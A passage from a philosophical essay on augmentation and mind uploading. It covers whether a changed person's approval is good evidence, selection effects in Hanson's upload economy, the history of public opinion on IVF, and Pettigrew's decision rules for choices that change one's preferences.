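We could also ask whether people who began with different values reach the same verdict. Suppose a hundred enthusiasts and a hundred sceptics try an augmentation and nearly all of them approve. Their original opinions can't explain the agreement, but the augmentation might have pushed everyone towards approval, as an addictive drug makes all sorts of people want more of it.

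Agreement would be stronger evidence if people reached it by different routes. If some took a drug, others had an implant and others studied for thirty years, and all reached the same view, one shared bias would be an unlikely explanation. In the psychedelics study, the more impressionable participants shifted their beliefs more. Perhaps such people learn more quickly from an unusual experience, but the finding is also what we would expect if suggestion played a part.

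We could run this comparison for augmentation if some sceptics volunteered. To run it for uploading, we would want uploads made by different methods and run by different companies. If only one company's customers were delighted, we should suspect that its software was causing the delight. Even if all the uploads agreed, that wouldn't show whether the original people had survived.

### Reasons that the unchanged person can accept

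An augmented mathematician may find a proof that nobody else could have found, and ordinary mathematicians can then check it line by line without trusting the implant. If changed people can justify their judgements similarly, how they reached them matters much less. Ruth's upload might say that it can follow conversations again and is no longer in pain, both benefits that Ruth valued at thirty. If it says that it no longer sees why she cared about having a body, it has reported the change without justifying it.

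A greatly augmented person's reasons may be too difficult to explain to us. Bostrom suggests that we may lack the brainpower to understand an enhanced person's concerns, as a chimpanzee lacks the brainpower to understand ours. So if an enhanced Ruth can't explain her verdict, we shouldn't infer that it is groundless.

We shouldn't be too impressed if an augmented person convinces us that her new preferences are better. Someone far cleverer than her audience might be able to make a good case for almost anything. We could check her record on questions with known answers, but being right about physics doesn't show that she is right about what is worth wanting.

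### Whether she would approve regardless

A recipient's approval of an augmentation is weak evidence that it is good if they would probably approve either way. The same applies to an upload's claim to be conscious. Suppose we think an augmentation is equally likely to be good or bad for people, and that 90 per cent of recipients would approve if it were good. If 20 per cent would approve even if it were bad, one recipient's approval should raise our confidence that it is good from 50 to about 82 per cent. If 80 per cent would, our confidence should rise only to about 53 per cent.

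If 10 per cent of recipients would complain about a good augmentation and 20 per cent about a bad one, a complaint would be stronger evidence than approval. A single complaint should lower our confidence that the augmentation is good from 50 to about 33 per cent.

Researchers could estimate these percentages for an augmentation by randomly assigning consenting volunteers to receive either an implant that improves memory or one that lifts mood without affecting memory. If both groups were equally pleased with their memories, their approval wouldn't depend on whether their memories had improved. The case of the woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder was an accidental version of this experiment, since she approved of a treatment that had not relieved her symptoms.

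Whoever runs an upload may also be able to edit it, and a company that received many complaints from its uploads could remove their tendency to complain instead of fixing the cause. We would need to rule out such editing before giving much weight to an upload's report that it was satisfied. An independent inspector could compare the running upload with the original scan, though some differences would come from what the upload had learned since.

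### Ten small steps

People may reach a radical option gradually, in which case there may be no single decision to test. Imagine a 100-point scale for how far someone's values have moved. Ruth at thirty is at 0, and a blissful being that wants nothing but bliss is at 100. Ruth would refuse to jump from 0 to 100, but at each stage she will willingly accept a shift of up to 10 points from the values she has then, so ten offers are enough to take her all the way.

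Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, worries that people will change their moods in small steps. Someone who now finds permanent bliss unappealing might, on a bad day, adjust her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less bad to her, and she adjusts her brain a little more. Sotala also takes from Bostrom a scenario in which people pay outside programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, then their decision-making. They cut away the parts of the brain they no longer use until no conscious experience is left.

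Sotala's argument assumes that the person keeps wanting more. If Ruth were slightly happier, she might have fewer bad days and so less reason to make another adjustment. But if she got used to her new mood, as people get used to other gains, she would soon be as dissatisfied as before and might well make another.

Bostrom recommends small steps. He argues that people may not know which parts of themselves they would be willing to give up until they know the options better, and that careful, incremental exploration may be necessary to find out. Blackford wants people to approach radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, stopping after each stage to assess their situation and decide again.

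If people augment themselves in small steps, they will discover whether an implant causes seizures or makes its users miserable while the implant is still modest. But this doesn't protect them from gradual drift in their values, because the earlier steps have also changed the person who judges the next one. When Ruth is at 50 and considers 60, she compares it with 50, and by then she may not mind what she lost on the way from 0. In an everyday case that Pettigrew mentions, someone who values independence joins the police, knowing that recruits nearly always take on the more conformist values of their colleagues.

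Ruth could instead measure every step from her starting point of 0. If she resolved never to move more than 30 points from it, she would stop after three steps. This limit would keep her from reaching 100, but also from reaching 40, even if she had good reasons for every step. Blackford points out that if our ancestors had foreseen changes we now welcome, such as the loss of many sexual taboos and of many reasons once given for going to war, they might have prevented them.

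A more flexible method would be to copy Merner and colleagues. At thirty, Ruth could write down what she would least like to lose, and after each step someone who knows her well could rate how much of it she still had. After a low rating she could continue, but she would have to explain why the loss was acceptable. The person rating her must not be changing along with her, because if her brother, for example, took the same steps at the same time, he might not notice a loss.

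Small steps might also help with the problem of explaining reasons. Ruth at 0 may not be able to understand Ruth at 100, but Ruth at 20 can probably understand Ruth at 30, and so on. But small misunderstandings can add up. If each of the ten explanations has a 90 per cent chance of preserving what matters, and these chances are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about 35 per cent.

### Aspiration

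People sometimes change their values slowly because they want better ones. Agnes Callard calls this aspiration in her 2018 book of that name, and Blackford applies the idea to enhancement. Someone who trains as a doctor or sets out to become an expert on classical music is trying to acquire a new outlook. She has some idea of what it will be like, perhaps a naive one, from watching people who already have it. Callard contrasts aspiration with adventure, which has no such definite aim, as when a young American travels to Europe to "find herself".

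Blackford thinks that radical enhancement can only be a risky adventure at present, because there are no role models yet. It could become an aspiration once many people had undergone it. But those role models would be changed people, and if the enhancement had induced their approval, later aspirants would be copying a mistake.

A music student and someone who keeps adjusting her mood may both change by 10 points at a time. But the student changes because she hears something in a string quartet that she used to miss, and she wouldn't have changed if there had been nothing to hear. In Sotala's story, each adjustment makes the next one seem acceptable, whatever bliss is really like. An implant could therefore help Ruth to aspire if it enabled her to follow the quartet and left her to decide whether she liked it. If it made her like quartets, her enjoyment might be real, but it would be no evidence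 that she had discovered anything in the music. Engineers may find it hard to build an implant that helps her follow the music without also changing what she likes, since even a current aimed at the circuits for movement can reach those for emotion.

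## Who takes the option, and how a population's values shift

A population can come to approve of uploading without anyone in it changing their mind. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 100 approve of uploading and do it, while the other 9,900 disapprove and refuse. The uploads copy themselves, doubling their number every year, so after seven years there are 12,800. If the 9,900 refusers are still there and still disapprove, support for uploading has risen from 1 per cent to 56 per cent.

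This is a selection effect, a change in a population's average values because some kinds of people take an option, or multiply, more than others. It normally works slowly. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. Even if every child stayed in the group and every couple had nine children, the group would need more than three generations to grow 128-fold, as the uploads did in seven years. A copy also starts out with all of the original's opinions, while children often reject their parents' opinions.

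The number of people who start the process makes little difference. If only 10 of the 100 uploads made copies, their copies would outnumber everyone else after ten years instead of seven.

### Hanson's upload economy

Copies cost money, so somebody must have a reason to pay for them. Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to lend her the money for a computer to run a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would have to find her own work and repay the loan. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living.

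Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and an uploaded lawyer thinks a copy's life would be worth living on anything above $30,000. Each new copy competes with the existing lawyers and lowers the wage a little, but she will keep agreeing to be copied until it reaches $30,000. If another upload is just as good at the job and would settle for $20,000, he will keep copying himself until the wage falls to that level. Most contract lawyers will then be copies of him. One willing person is enough to bring the wage down, even though nearly every other lawyer may find this appalling.

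When copies of one upload fill a profession, his attitude to work and money becomes the usual one there. This could happen even where no upload has the right training, because copies could borrow money to learn the trade. Hanson therefore expects most uploads to end up with the values of a few early ones, who were willing to work for the lowest wages and valued life even when it was hard.

People who copied themselves simply because they liked the idea would be numerous at first, but in the long run selection would favour those who treated copies as an investment and spent nothing on frills. Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose an upload could make a copy for a venture that will probably fail and leave the copy unable to pay for the computer it runs on. An upload who thinks of that as dying will decline, while one who thinks of it as no worse than getting too drunk to remember a party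 will accept. If such ventures pay off on average, uploads who accept them will become more common. A strong desire for children would be a disadvantage, because copying a trained adult is much cheaper than raising a child.

In a later book, Hanson describes such a world in detail. Most uploads are copies of about a thousand people, roughly one in eight million of today's population. They are as able and driven as Olympic medallists or heads of state. They live in beautiful virtual surroundings, but most work at least half their waking hours and earn barely enough to exist. At any moment, most are short-lived copies made for a task of a few hours. People who never uploaded live far from the upload cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments.

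Hanson thinks that most of these uploads would consider being an upload good. They may well be right about their own lives, and if there are billions of them, that matters a great deal. But investors would have chosen to copy people who would like such a life, so the uploads' satisfaction is little evidence that the rest of us would like it. Investors would probably not lend money to copy Ruth, who is eighty and has a failing memory.

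Two things could prevent this outcome. Hanson assumes that uploads arrive before artificial intelligence that can do everything people can, which looks less likely now than it did in 1994. If machines could do a lawyer's work more cheaply, nobody would have a commercial reason to copy the lawyer. Copies might also become less alike. Hanson notes that identical twins who live together differ more than those reared apart, and he expects a member of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different, including in values.

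Governments could also forbid copying. Hanson would rather they taxed it and compensated the losers, because he expects uploading to increase total wealth enough to make almost everyone better off. He adds that a ban would only delay uploading until computers were cheaper, when the first few uploads could fill the job market even faster. He tells people who don't want to be copied to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". But he measures the gains in money, and more money doesn't compensate someone who minds that hardly anyone shares her values any more.

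### Minds without the things we value

Bostrom is much more worried about this kind of competition. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he asks whether it could produce a world full of intelligence but containing nothing we care about. In one of his two scenarios, which Sotala borrowed, people outsource their thinking until no conscious experience is left. In the other, minds may stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work. Humour, art, play and friendship presumably helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, or at least didn't hinder them too much. A mind without these might do better in a future economy, and if so, such minds would multiply.

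A group that loses a competition can shrink as a share of the population without dying out. If the population grew a thousandfold and only 1 per cent still enjoyed art and play, there would be ten times as many such people as there are now. These people would be in danger only if the tireless workers bid up the price of energy and space beyond what people who enjoy art and play could afford.

Bostrom's remedy is coordinated control over which kinds of mind can multiply. A global authority could, for instance, tax minds that had given up everything except work and subsidise those that hadn't. He uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. But he acknowledges in *What is a Singleton?* that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a divided world, a state that adopts a ruinous economic system may be overtaken by its rivals.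 But competition between states can penalise good policies too. A state that protected people who liked to play might be overtaken by one that let tireless workers multiply.

Bostrom judges these futures by present values. A defender of step 5, the claim that the later judgement is better placed, might object that the tireless workers could be right that play is a waste of time. One reply is that selection would give them this opinion whether or not it was true, because minds that hold it produce more. But the same reply applies to our own opinion. Hanson points out that our liking for comfort, leisure and friendship probably spread because it helped our ancestors to multiply. If an origin in selection is enough to discredit an opinion, it discredits both the workers' opinion and ours. We would then need some other reason to think that play is worthwhile, such as what it is like to play.

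### Accepting an option under pressure

Competition can also change people's choices without changing their values. Imagine every lawyer in a city can get a brain implant that makes her work faster but gives her headaches. The numbers in the table show how good one lawyer's life would be.

| | The other lawyers refuse | The other lawyers accept |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 10 | 4 |
| She accepts | 13 | 8 |

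If the other lawyers refuse the implant, a lawyer can take their clients by accepting it, and gets 13 instead of 10. If they accept, she needs the implant to keep up, and gets 8 instead of 4. She should accept either way, and so should everyone else. They all end up with 8, although they would have had 10 if nobody had accepted. Someone who saw that every lawyer had chosen an implant might conclude that lawyers liked them.

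Now suppose the implant also makes the work more interesting, which adds 3 to the life of anyone who has it. Every lawyer still accepts, but they end up with 11 and are better off than before. Uptake is 100 per cent in both cases, so it can't tell us which one we are looking at. A vote could. If researchers asked the lawyers whether they would support a ban that applied to everyone, they would say yes in the first case and no in the second. (The clients, who might get faster service, should have a say too.)

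We could also look at people under less pressure. In Hanson's economy, someone with shares in the firms that lend to uploads can stop working and still grow richer, while someone who lives on wages may have to upload to keep a job. If wage earners mostly uploaded and shareholders mostly refused, we should suspect the wage earners were protecting their incomes. If both groups uploaded at the same rate, that explanation would look weaker, although shareholders might be under social pressure instead.

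At eighty, Ruth has no career to protect, but most of her friends are uploads by the time the clinic makes its offer. When she said "never" at thirty, she probably imagined a world where nearly everyone she knew still had a body. She may always have most wanted to live in a body among friends with bodies, then to be an upload among uploads, and least wanted to be left behind. In that case, her "never" and her signature on the consent form express the same preferences, and signing is no evidence that the world is better with uploading in it.

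### In vitro fertilisation

Standards can change as well. People often cite in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in a womb, as a technology that the public first condemned and later accepted. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978.

Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* cites a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority of Americans believed that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (2003) reports that Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults in early August 1978, less than two weeks after the first IVF birth, and found that 93 per cent had heard about it. Asked whether they opposed the procedure because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would help couples who couldn't otherwise have a child, 60 per cent were in favour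 and 28 per cent opposed. Fifty-three per cent said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and had no other way to have one, and 36 per cent said they wouldn't.

These polls asked different questions, so the apparent reversal of opinion within nine years may partly reflect their wording. "Producing test tube babies" may suggest a factory, whereas Gallup's question mentioned childless couples. The Conversation also argues that the hostile press coverage of the time misrepresented public opinion. Without polls that asked the same question before and after the birth, we can't tell how many people the birth persuaded.

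In a second poll from August 1978, Harris interviewed 1,501 American women and found that support for IVF came with conditions. The Ethics Advisory Board, a federal body considering whether the government should fund IVF research, reported the results. Eighty-five per cent thought IVF should be an option for couples who couldn't otherwise have children. Yet 63 per cent wanted it banned as standard treatment until researchers knew whether it made birth defects more likely, and only 24 per cent wanted it available immediately. If they couldn't have children themselves, 57 per cent would rather adopt and 21 per cent would rather use IVF.

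By 2003, more than a million IVF babies had been born. A woman who had wanted to wait for evidence about birth defects could therefore have changed her mind about IVF by learning something, as step 5 requires, without changing her standards. Someone who had objected that IVF was unnatural, and who gradually stopped minding, is a different case, because people already knew in 1978 how unnatural it was.

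The best evidence of change over time comes from 14 Australian polls, which Kovacs, Morgan and Wood describe in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. Pollsters asked people whether they approved of IVF to help married couples who couldn't have children. Approval rose from 77 per cent in 1981, when Australia had a series of IVF births, to 86 per cent in 2001.

Even this rise needn't mean that anyone changed their mind. Suppose a third of Australian adults in 1981 had died by 2001, and that 65 per cent of them had approved of IVF, compared with 83 per cent of the rest. If 92 per cent of the young adults who replaced them approved, average approval would rise from 77 to 86 per cent, with every survivor giving the same answer as before. These figures are invented, but researchers would have to follow the same people over time to rule out this kind of explanation.

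British institutions did change their approach to IVF. *Robert Edwards*, an account of the scientist who developed IVF with the surgeon Patrick Steptoe, relates that most of the medical and scientific establishment refused to debate the ethics of IVF seriously before 1978. After the first IVF birth that year, bodies such as the Medical Research Council and the British Medical Association gradually moved from an almost visceral rejection to examining the issues. Their later judgement deserves more trust than their earlier one because they had thought about the question, not because it came later.

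After decades of use, most Americans accept IVF, but they are still divided over destroying the embryos it produces. In Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, a May 2024 poll, 82 per cent called IVF morally acceptable and 10 per cent called it wrong. Only 49 per cent called destroying frozen IVF embryos acceptable, and 43 per cent called it wrong. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), a quarter of adults favoured a law against destroying such embryos, about a third opposed one, and the rest took neither side.

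The technology may have made the embryo more controversial. Historians at the University of Cambridge compare two magazine covers. In 1969, *Life* showed a fetus in a dish, with its umbilical cord and placenta, next to a photograph of a mother and baby. In 1978, *Time* showed a test tube and no mother. The historians see this as part of a wider change, in which people stopped thinking of the embryo as part of a woman's body and began to see it, from fertilisation onwards, as a separate being. Someone who sees it that way has more reason to object to destroying it.

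### Technologies that did not win people over

If we ask only about technologies that people now accept, we will always find that the public came round. Human cloning is a useful contrast because nobody is known to have produced a cloned child. In Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998), a poll of 1,031 Americans, 86 per cent disapproved of using cloning to let parents have a twin at a later date, and 13 per cent approved. When the purpose was to give infertile couples more embryos to improve their chance of conceiving, 63 per cent disapproved and 33 per cent approved. A healthy cloned baby might have changed many minds, as Louise Brown is supposed to have done, or the objections might have survived. We can't find out which from the history of IVF.

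Genetically modified food shows that a technology can spread widely and still be distrusted. Most of the maize and soya grown in the United States is genetically modified, yet many Americans suspect that such food is bad for them. Farmers chose the seeds, often because they made weeds or insects cheaper to control, and a farmer with higher costs than her neighbours may struggle to stay in business. Shoppers had much less to gain and often didn't know what they were buying. The area planted therefore reflects farmers' costs rather than what the public wants to eat.

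People can also accept a technique and become more hostile to one of its uses. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* reports that about two thirds of Australians disapproved of using IVF to choose a child's sex in both 2007 and 2016. The share who strongly disapproved rose from 31 to 40 per cent, although IVF was by then an ordinary treatment. People might similarly come to accept uploading as a treatment for failing memory and still detest the idea of making a million copies of one person.

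### How technologies change moral standards

Philosophers use the term technomoral change for how technology alters moral beliefs and practices. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (2022), argue that moral uncertainty is an important part of why this happens. A new technology puts people in situations where their existing rules give no clear answer, so they have to work out what to think. Their cases are the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death. In the case of brain death, ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, so doctors had to ask whether such a patient was alive.

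Uploading would raise many questions of this kind. Our rules about marriage, property and punishment assume that each person has one body and one life. Hanson asks which copies a court should punish when one commits a crime, and nobody has needed a rule about that before. If people changed their standards by thinking such cases through, we would have some reason to respect the result. But people can also settle on an answer because it is convenient, or because they are tired of arguing.

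In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher proposes that researchers study future values systematically. An axiology is a view about what is good and bad, whose interests matter, and which goods and beings matter most. Danaher says it can change in three ways. People can widen or narrow the circle of beings they care about, start or stop counting something as good, or rank the same goods differently. Uploading could bring about all three. People might start to care about the welfare of uploads, stop counting physical health as a good, and rank productivity above leisure.

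Some of these changes begin with ideas, as when someone points out an inconsistency in people's beliefs, and others begin with material conditions. Danaher draws on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that a technology can affect morality by making new actions possible or by changing the concepts people use. IVF gave infertile couples a new way to have children, and the magazine covers suggest that it also changed the concepts people use.

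Danaher summarises a much larger example from the historian Ian Morris, who argues that societies develop values that suit the way they get their energy. Foragers had little control over their food supply and needed to share, so they valued equality. Farming societies depended on heavy manual labour, often by slaves, and came to see inequality of wealth and rank as right. Societies that run on fossil fuels value political and gender equality more than farmers did, though they tolerate large differences in wealth.

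If Morris is right, his account is a problem for anyone who trusts later standards because they are later. A forager might have foreseen that her descendants would keep slaves and think it proper. They could have replied that she was judging farming from outside, and would understand once she had lived in a settled society. Most of us would side with her. We would also side with modern critics of slavery, who came later than the farmers, so the order of the judgements doesn't determine which one we think is better.

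Danaher applies a similar idea to the coming decades, suggesting that a society's values will depend on whether it relies mainly on individual, group or machine intelligence. On this model, implants that made individuals cleverer would encourage people to value self-reliance, while technologies that helped groups think together would encourage other values. So people who decide which kind of augmentation to develop may also influence the standards by which later generations judge it.

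He presents this as informed speculation, meant to map the possibilities rather than predict which one will happen. He intends the map to be useful whether or not present values are correct. It may show where progress lies if they are mistaken, and it shows which changes to guard against if they are correct, but we can't use it to determine which is the case.

### Separating the causes

Suppose that, in surveys, the share of people who would choose to upload rises from 20 to 70 per cent over fifty years. Ruth, who is thirty at the start and says she would never upload, somehow learns the later figure in advance and wonders whether she should reconsider.

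Researchers could first count each family of copies as one person. Suppose this removes 20 of the 50 points. Those 20 points came from the copying of people who like uploading, which could happen whether or not uploading was good for anyone else. Ruth can ignore them unless she resembles the people who were copied.

Next, the researchers could ask people whether they would still upload if their friends and competitors didn't. Suppose the share who say yes drops by another 15 points. Those people's answers show Ruth that refusing now puts people at a disadvantage, so if she ever faces the same pressure, she may be wise to accept too. But their answers don't show that uploading made their lives better than they would have been if nobody had done it, and some of them may wish that someone had banned it in time.

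The last 15 points come from people who now think better of uploading itself, and Ruth should ask them why. Hanson wondered whether uploads might go mad after a few hundred years of experience. If some people changed their minds because uploads running at high speed had gone through that much experience and stayed sane, they have given Ruth a reason she can accept by her existing standards. Others may say only that living in a body has come to seem quaint. They could be right, but so far they have given her no such reason, just as the farmers gave the forager none.

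## Decision rules for choices that change preferences

Suppose Ruth, now eighty, knows exactly what uploading would do to her. She knows that the procedure works, that the upload would be conscious, and that it would be her. She also knows how uploading would change what she wants. She may still not know what to do, because her present values favour one option and the values she would acquire favour the other.

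The table shows how much each life is worth by each set of values.

| | Staying biological | Uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 10 | 2 |
| Ruth as an upload | 3 | 12 |

If she stays biological, she will keep her present values and go on rating her life at 10. (In practice she would be unsure of these figures and would have to average over the possibilities.)

### Three rules

The simplest rule is to choose by one's present values. By Ruth's present values, staying is worth 10 and uploading is worth 2, so under this rule she should stay. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes a case where the rule looks foolish. If Erik pays an extra £50 into his pension this month, he will get a free trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip now, so by his present values it may well be worth £50. But he will probably hate the rides when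 he is ninety.

We could instead judge each life by the preferences of the person who will be living it. Erik would then keep his £50. Ruth would upload, because the upload would rate its life at 12 and a biological Ruth would rate hers at 10. But she might object that this rule ignores her current preferences, by which uploading is worth only 2. The 12 comes from preferences that the procedure would give her.

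Pettigrew had spent over a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He proposes a compromise that treats a person's past, present and future selves like the members of a committee. Each self gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. To value an option, the person multiplies the utility that each self in that life would give it by that self's weight, and adds up the results.

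Leave out Ruth's past selves, and let w be the weight on her present self, so that her later self gets 1 − w. The two options are then worth:

- staying: 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10
- uploading: 2w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 10w

Uploading is the better choice only if w, the weight given to her present self's values, is below 0.2. If both selves count equally, uploading is worth 7 and she should stay as she is. If w is 0.1, uploading is worth 11 and she should go ahead. Using only her present values means setting w to 1, and using only the values of the person she becomes means setting it to 0.

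Pettigrew combines the selves' utilities but not their beliefs. All of Ruth's selves want to believe what is true, so none of them can object to her relying on her present beliefs if those beliefs take all her evidence into account. But they want different things from life, and a later self could reasonably object if Ruth considered only what she wants now.

The calculation leaves out the 3 in the table, which is the upload's rating of biological life, because nobody will ever hold that opinion if Ruth stays. If we counted it, staying would be worth 10w + 3(1 − w), and uploading would win whenever w was below about 0.53. The result therefore depends on which selves we count as well as on how much weight each one gets. Pettigrew counts only the selves who exist in the life being evaluated. That seems right, since otherwise Ruth would have to consider the preferences of every person she might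 have become.

### Being glad afterwards

Ruth will be glad of her choice whether she stays or uploads. If she stays, she will prefer her life to uploading by 10 to 2, and if she uploads, she will prefer her new life to the old one by 12 to 3. So she can't decide between the options by asking which one she would later endorse.

It is often sensible to choose something because you expect to endorse the choice later. Someone who can't decide whether to go for a run may go because she knows she will be glad afterwards. Pettigrew contrasts this with the case of Deborah, who wants a baby and currently has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk her child won't face if she waits three months. But she knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child so much that she wouldn't swap it for the different child she could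 have had. She can truthfully say that she will be glad she didn't wait, but this is a terrible reason not to wait.

Deborah's reasoning wrongly ignores her present values. Pettigrew also faults it for relying on whether she would be glad of her choice. Being glad of an option only means rating it above the alternative, and a person can do that while rating both very low. In his example, a reader chooses between a bleak novel and a cheerful one. Whichever she reads, she will be absorbed in it and prefer it to the other. But the bleak one will leave her in such low spirits that she puts little value on having read either. If she doesn't mind now which she reads, she should pick the cheerful one, even though she would be glad of either choice.

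The same applies to how glad someone is. Ruth's upload prefers its life to her old one by 9 points, and a biological Ruth would prefer hers to uploading by 8. If the procedure also made the upload despise biological life and rate it at −50, the upload would prefer its own life by 62 points, even though that life would still be worth only 12.

Sometimes every option leads to regret. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the novel poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it. A rule that permitted only choices people would be glad of would therefore rule out both of her options, although it would allow Ruth to choose either of hers.

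Governments face a similar difficulty. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In 2019 L. A. Paul and Sunstein examined what happens to this standard when a policy changes the people who do the judging, in which case it may give no single answer. Suppose a city books every eighty-year-old an appointment at the upload clinic, which they are free to cancel. Most keep it, and a year later they say they are better off. If the city had discouraged them from uploading instead, they would have said they were better off staying biological, so officials could use the standard to defend either policy.

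### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

To say that the upload's 12 is more than Ruth's 10, we have to assume that both numbers are on the same scale. This is a strong assumption, because utilities have no natural unit or zero.

Decision theorists usually measure utilities with imaginary gambles, using a method developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They might give Ruth's best possible outcome a utility of 20 and her worst a utility of 0. They then ask her to imagine a gamble between the two, and to say what chance of the best outcome would make the gamble as good as her present life. If she says 50 per cent, her present life has a utility of 0.5 × 20 = 10. The 20 was arbitrary, though. If they had used 40, all her utilities would have doubled, and the new figures would describe her preferences equally well.

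Someone who measured the upload separately might therefore get 6 and 24 instead of 3 and 12, even though the upload would be the same. Uploading would then be worth 2w + 24(1 − w), and it would be the better choice whenever w was below about 0.64, instead of 0.2. With equal weights, uploading would now beat staying by 13 to 10, so Ruth should upload, whereas before she should have stayed.

Moving the zero matters just as much. If we subtract 3 from both of the upload's original figures, they become 0 and 9, and uploading loses whatever weights we use. None of these changes affects whether each self prefers its own life, but that fact can't settle Ruth's choice.

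One proposed remedy is to give everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects that what people happen to imagine would then affect how much they value things. His example is Michael, who keeps thinking up more horrible tortures. Each becomes his new worst outcome, which raises the utility of a lemon ice cream although he likes it no more than before. If the scale covered only Ruth's two options, this remedy would also settle her choice in advance. Staying would be worth 1 and uploading 1 − w, so she should stay if her present self had any weight.

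Another remedy is to find two outcomes that the person values exactly as much after the change as before, and use them to put her old and new values on the same scale. For example, uploading might not affect how much Ruth enjoys Bach or Mozart. But Pettigrew points out that nobody gets such an outcome on its own. Ruth would listen to Bach either as a biological person or as an upload, and her opinion of both lives has changed. Only the amount that Bach adds to a life has stayed the same, which fixes the unit of the scale but not its zero.

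Pettigrew's own solution is to compare a change in value with a difference in value. Suppose Ruth now values dying tomorrow at 0, uploading at 2, living on bedridden at 3, and her ordinary biological life at 10. Her upload might judge that its opinion of uploading has risen by as much as the gap she used to see between her ordinary life and death. That gap was 10, so uploading is now worth 12. The upload might also judge that its opinion of her ordinary life has fallen by as much as the gap she used to see between that life and being bedridden. That gap was 7, so her old life is now worth 3. Two such comparisons fix both the unit and the zero of the upload's scale.

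This explains what it could mean to put two selves on one scale. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make these comparisons, but the evidence on memory is discouraging. The former colostomy patients may have misremembered their own experience, and an upload of Ruth might be just as wrong about how much she enjoyed having a body. Ruth also needs the answer before she chooses, when there is no upload of her to ask.

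*The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) questions the use of gambles to measure utilities. This method assumes that a chance of something matters only because of what one might get. But for a mountaineer, danger is part of what makes a climb worthwhile, and without it the climb would be a different experience. Randell argues that many transformative choices are similar. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as her colleagues, and part of her later pride comes from having run that risk and kept caring about her students. If so, her answers to questions about gambles won't accurately measure how much she values teaching. This could be a serious problem for someone who volunteers to be the first upload because the outcome is unknown. It matters less for Ruth, who would be delighted if uploading involved no risk.

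### Setting the weights

Even with a common scale, Ruth has to choose the weight w, and Pettigrew's rule doesn't specify its value. He thinks rationality permits a wide range of weights, though some are more reasonable than others. He suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of one's memories and values.

Burri (2022) argues in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that Pettigrew's approach gives people little practical guidance. She discusses his example of Fernando, who can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to make the promise now, but knows that when he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives more weight to selves who resemble his present self, he should make the promise.

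Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this too, but Burri objects that it can accommodate almost any answer. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

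Burri is right that the rule can't make Ruth's decision for her, but it does rule some things out. If her upload would rate its life at only 9, no choice of weights would justify uploading. The rule also shows how much weight she would have to give her later self:

minimum weight on the later self = (value of staying − present value of uploading) ÷ (later value of uploading − present value of uploading)

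For Ruth this is (10 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2) = 0.8. In a similar case from Pettigrew, Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values, or a police officer, which would change them. The conservation job is worth 6 to her. Police work is worth 2 by her present values and 18 by the values she would acquire. She should join the police if she gives her later self a weight of more than (6 − 2) ÷ (18 − 2) = 0.25. So people who agree about the utilities can see how far they disagree about the weights.

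The weights also depend on how we count selves. Suppose Ruth treats each year of her life as a separate self, gives them all equal weight, and counts this year as her present self. If five more years follow, her present self has a weight of one sixth, which is below 0.2, so she should upload. An upload might live for centuries, in which case her present values would hardly count. She could avoid this by giving distant years less weight, but then she would need a way to decide how much less.

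If the weights are so open, decision theory may not suit such choices. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit held a view like this, and a post on Oxford University Press's blog credits her with identifying the problem before Paul. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she suggests that decision theory works only for middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies.

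In an earlier essay, *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" to mean making a big personal decision that transforms the person who makes it, and distinguishes it from converting and drifting. Ruth would be opting if she signed the clinic's form knowing that it would change her, and drifting if she replaced a little of her brain each year without ever asking where this was leading. The distinction matters for all three rules above because each assumes that the person sees the whole choice and makes it once. Someone who drifts may never compare 2 with 12.

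### Making people easy to please

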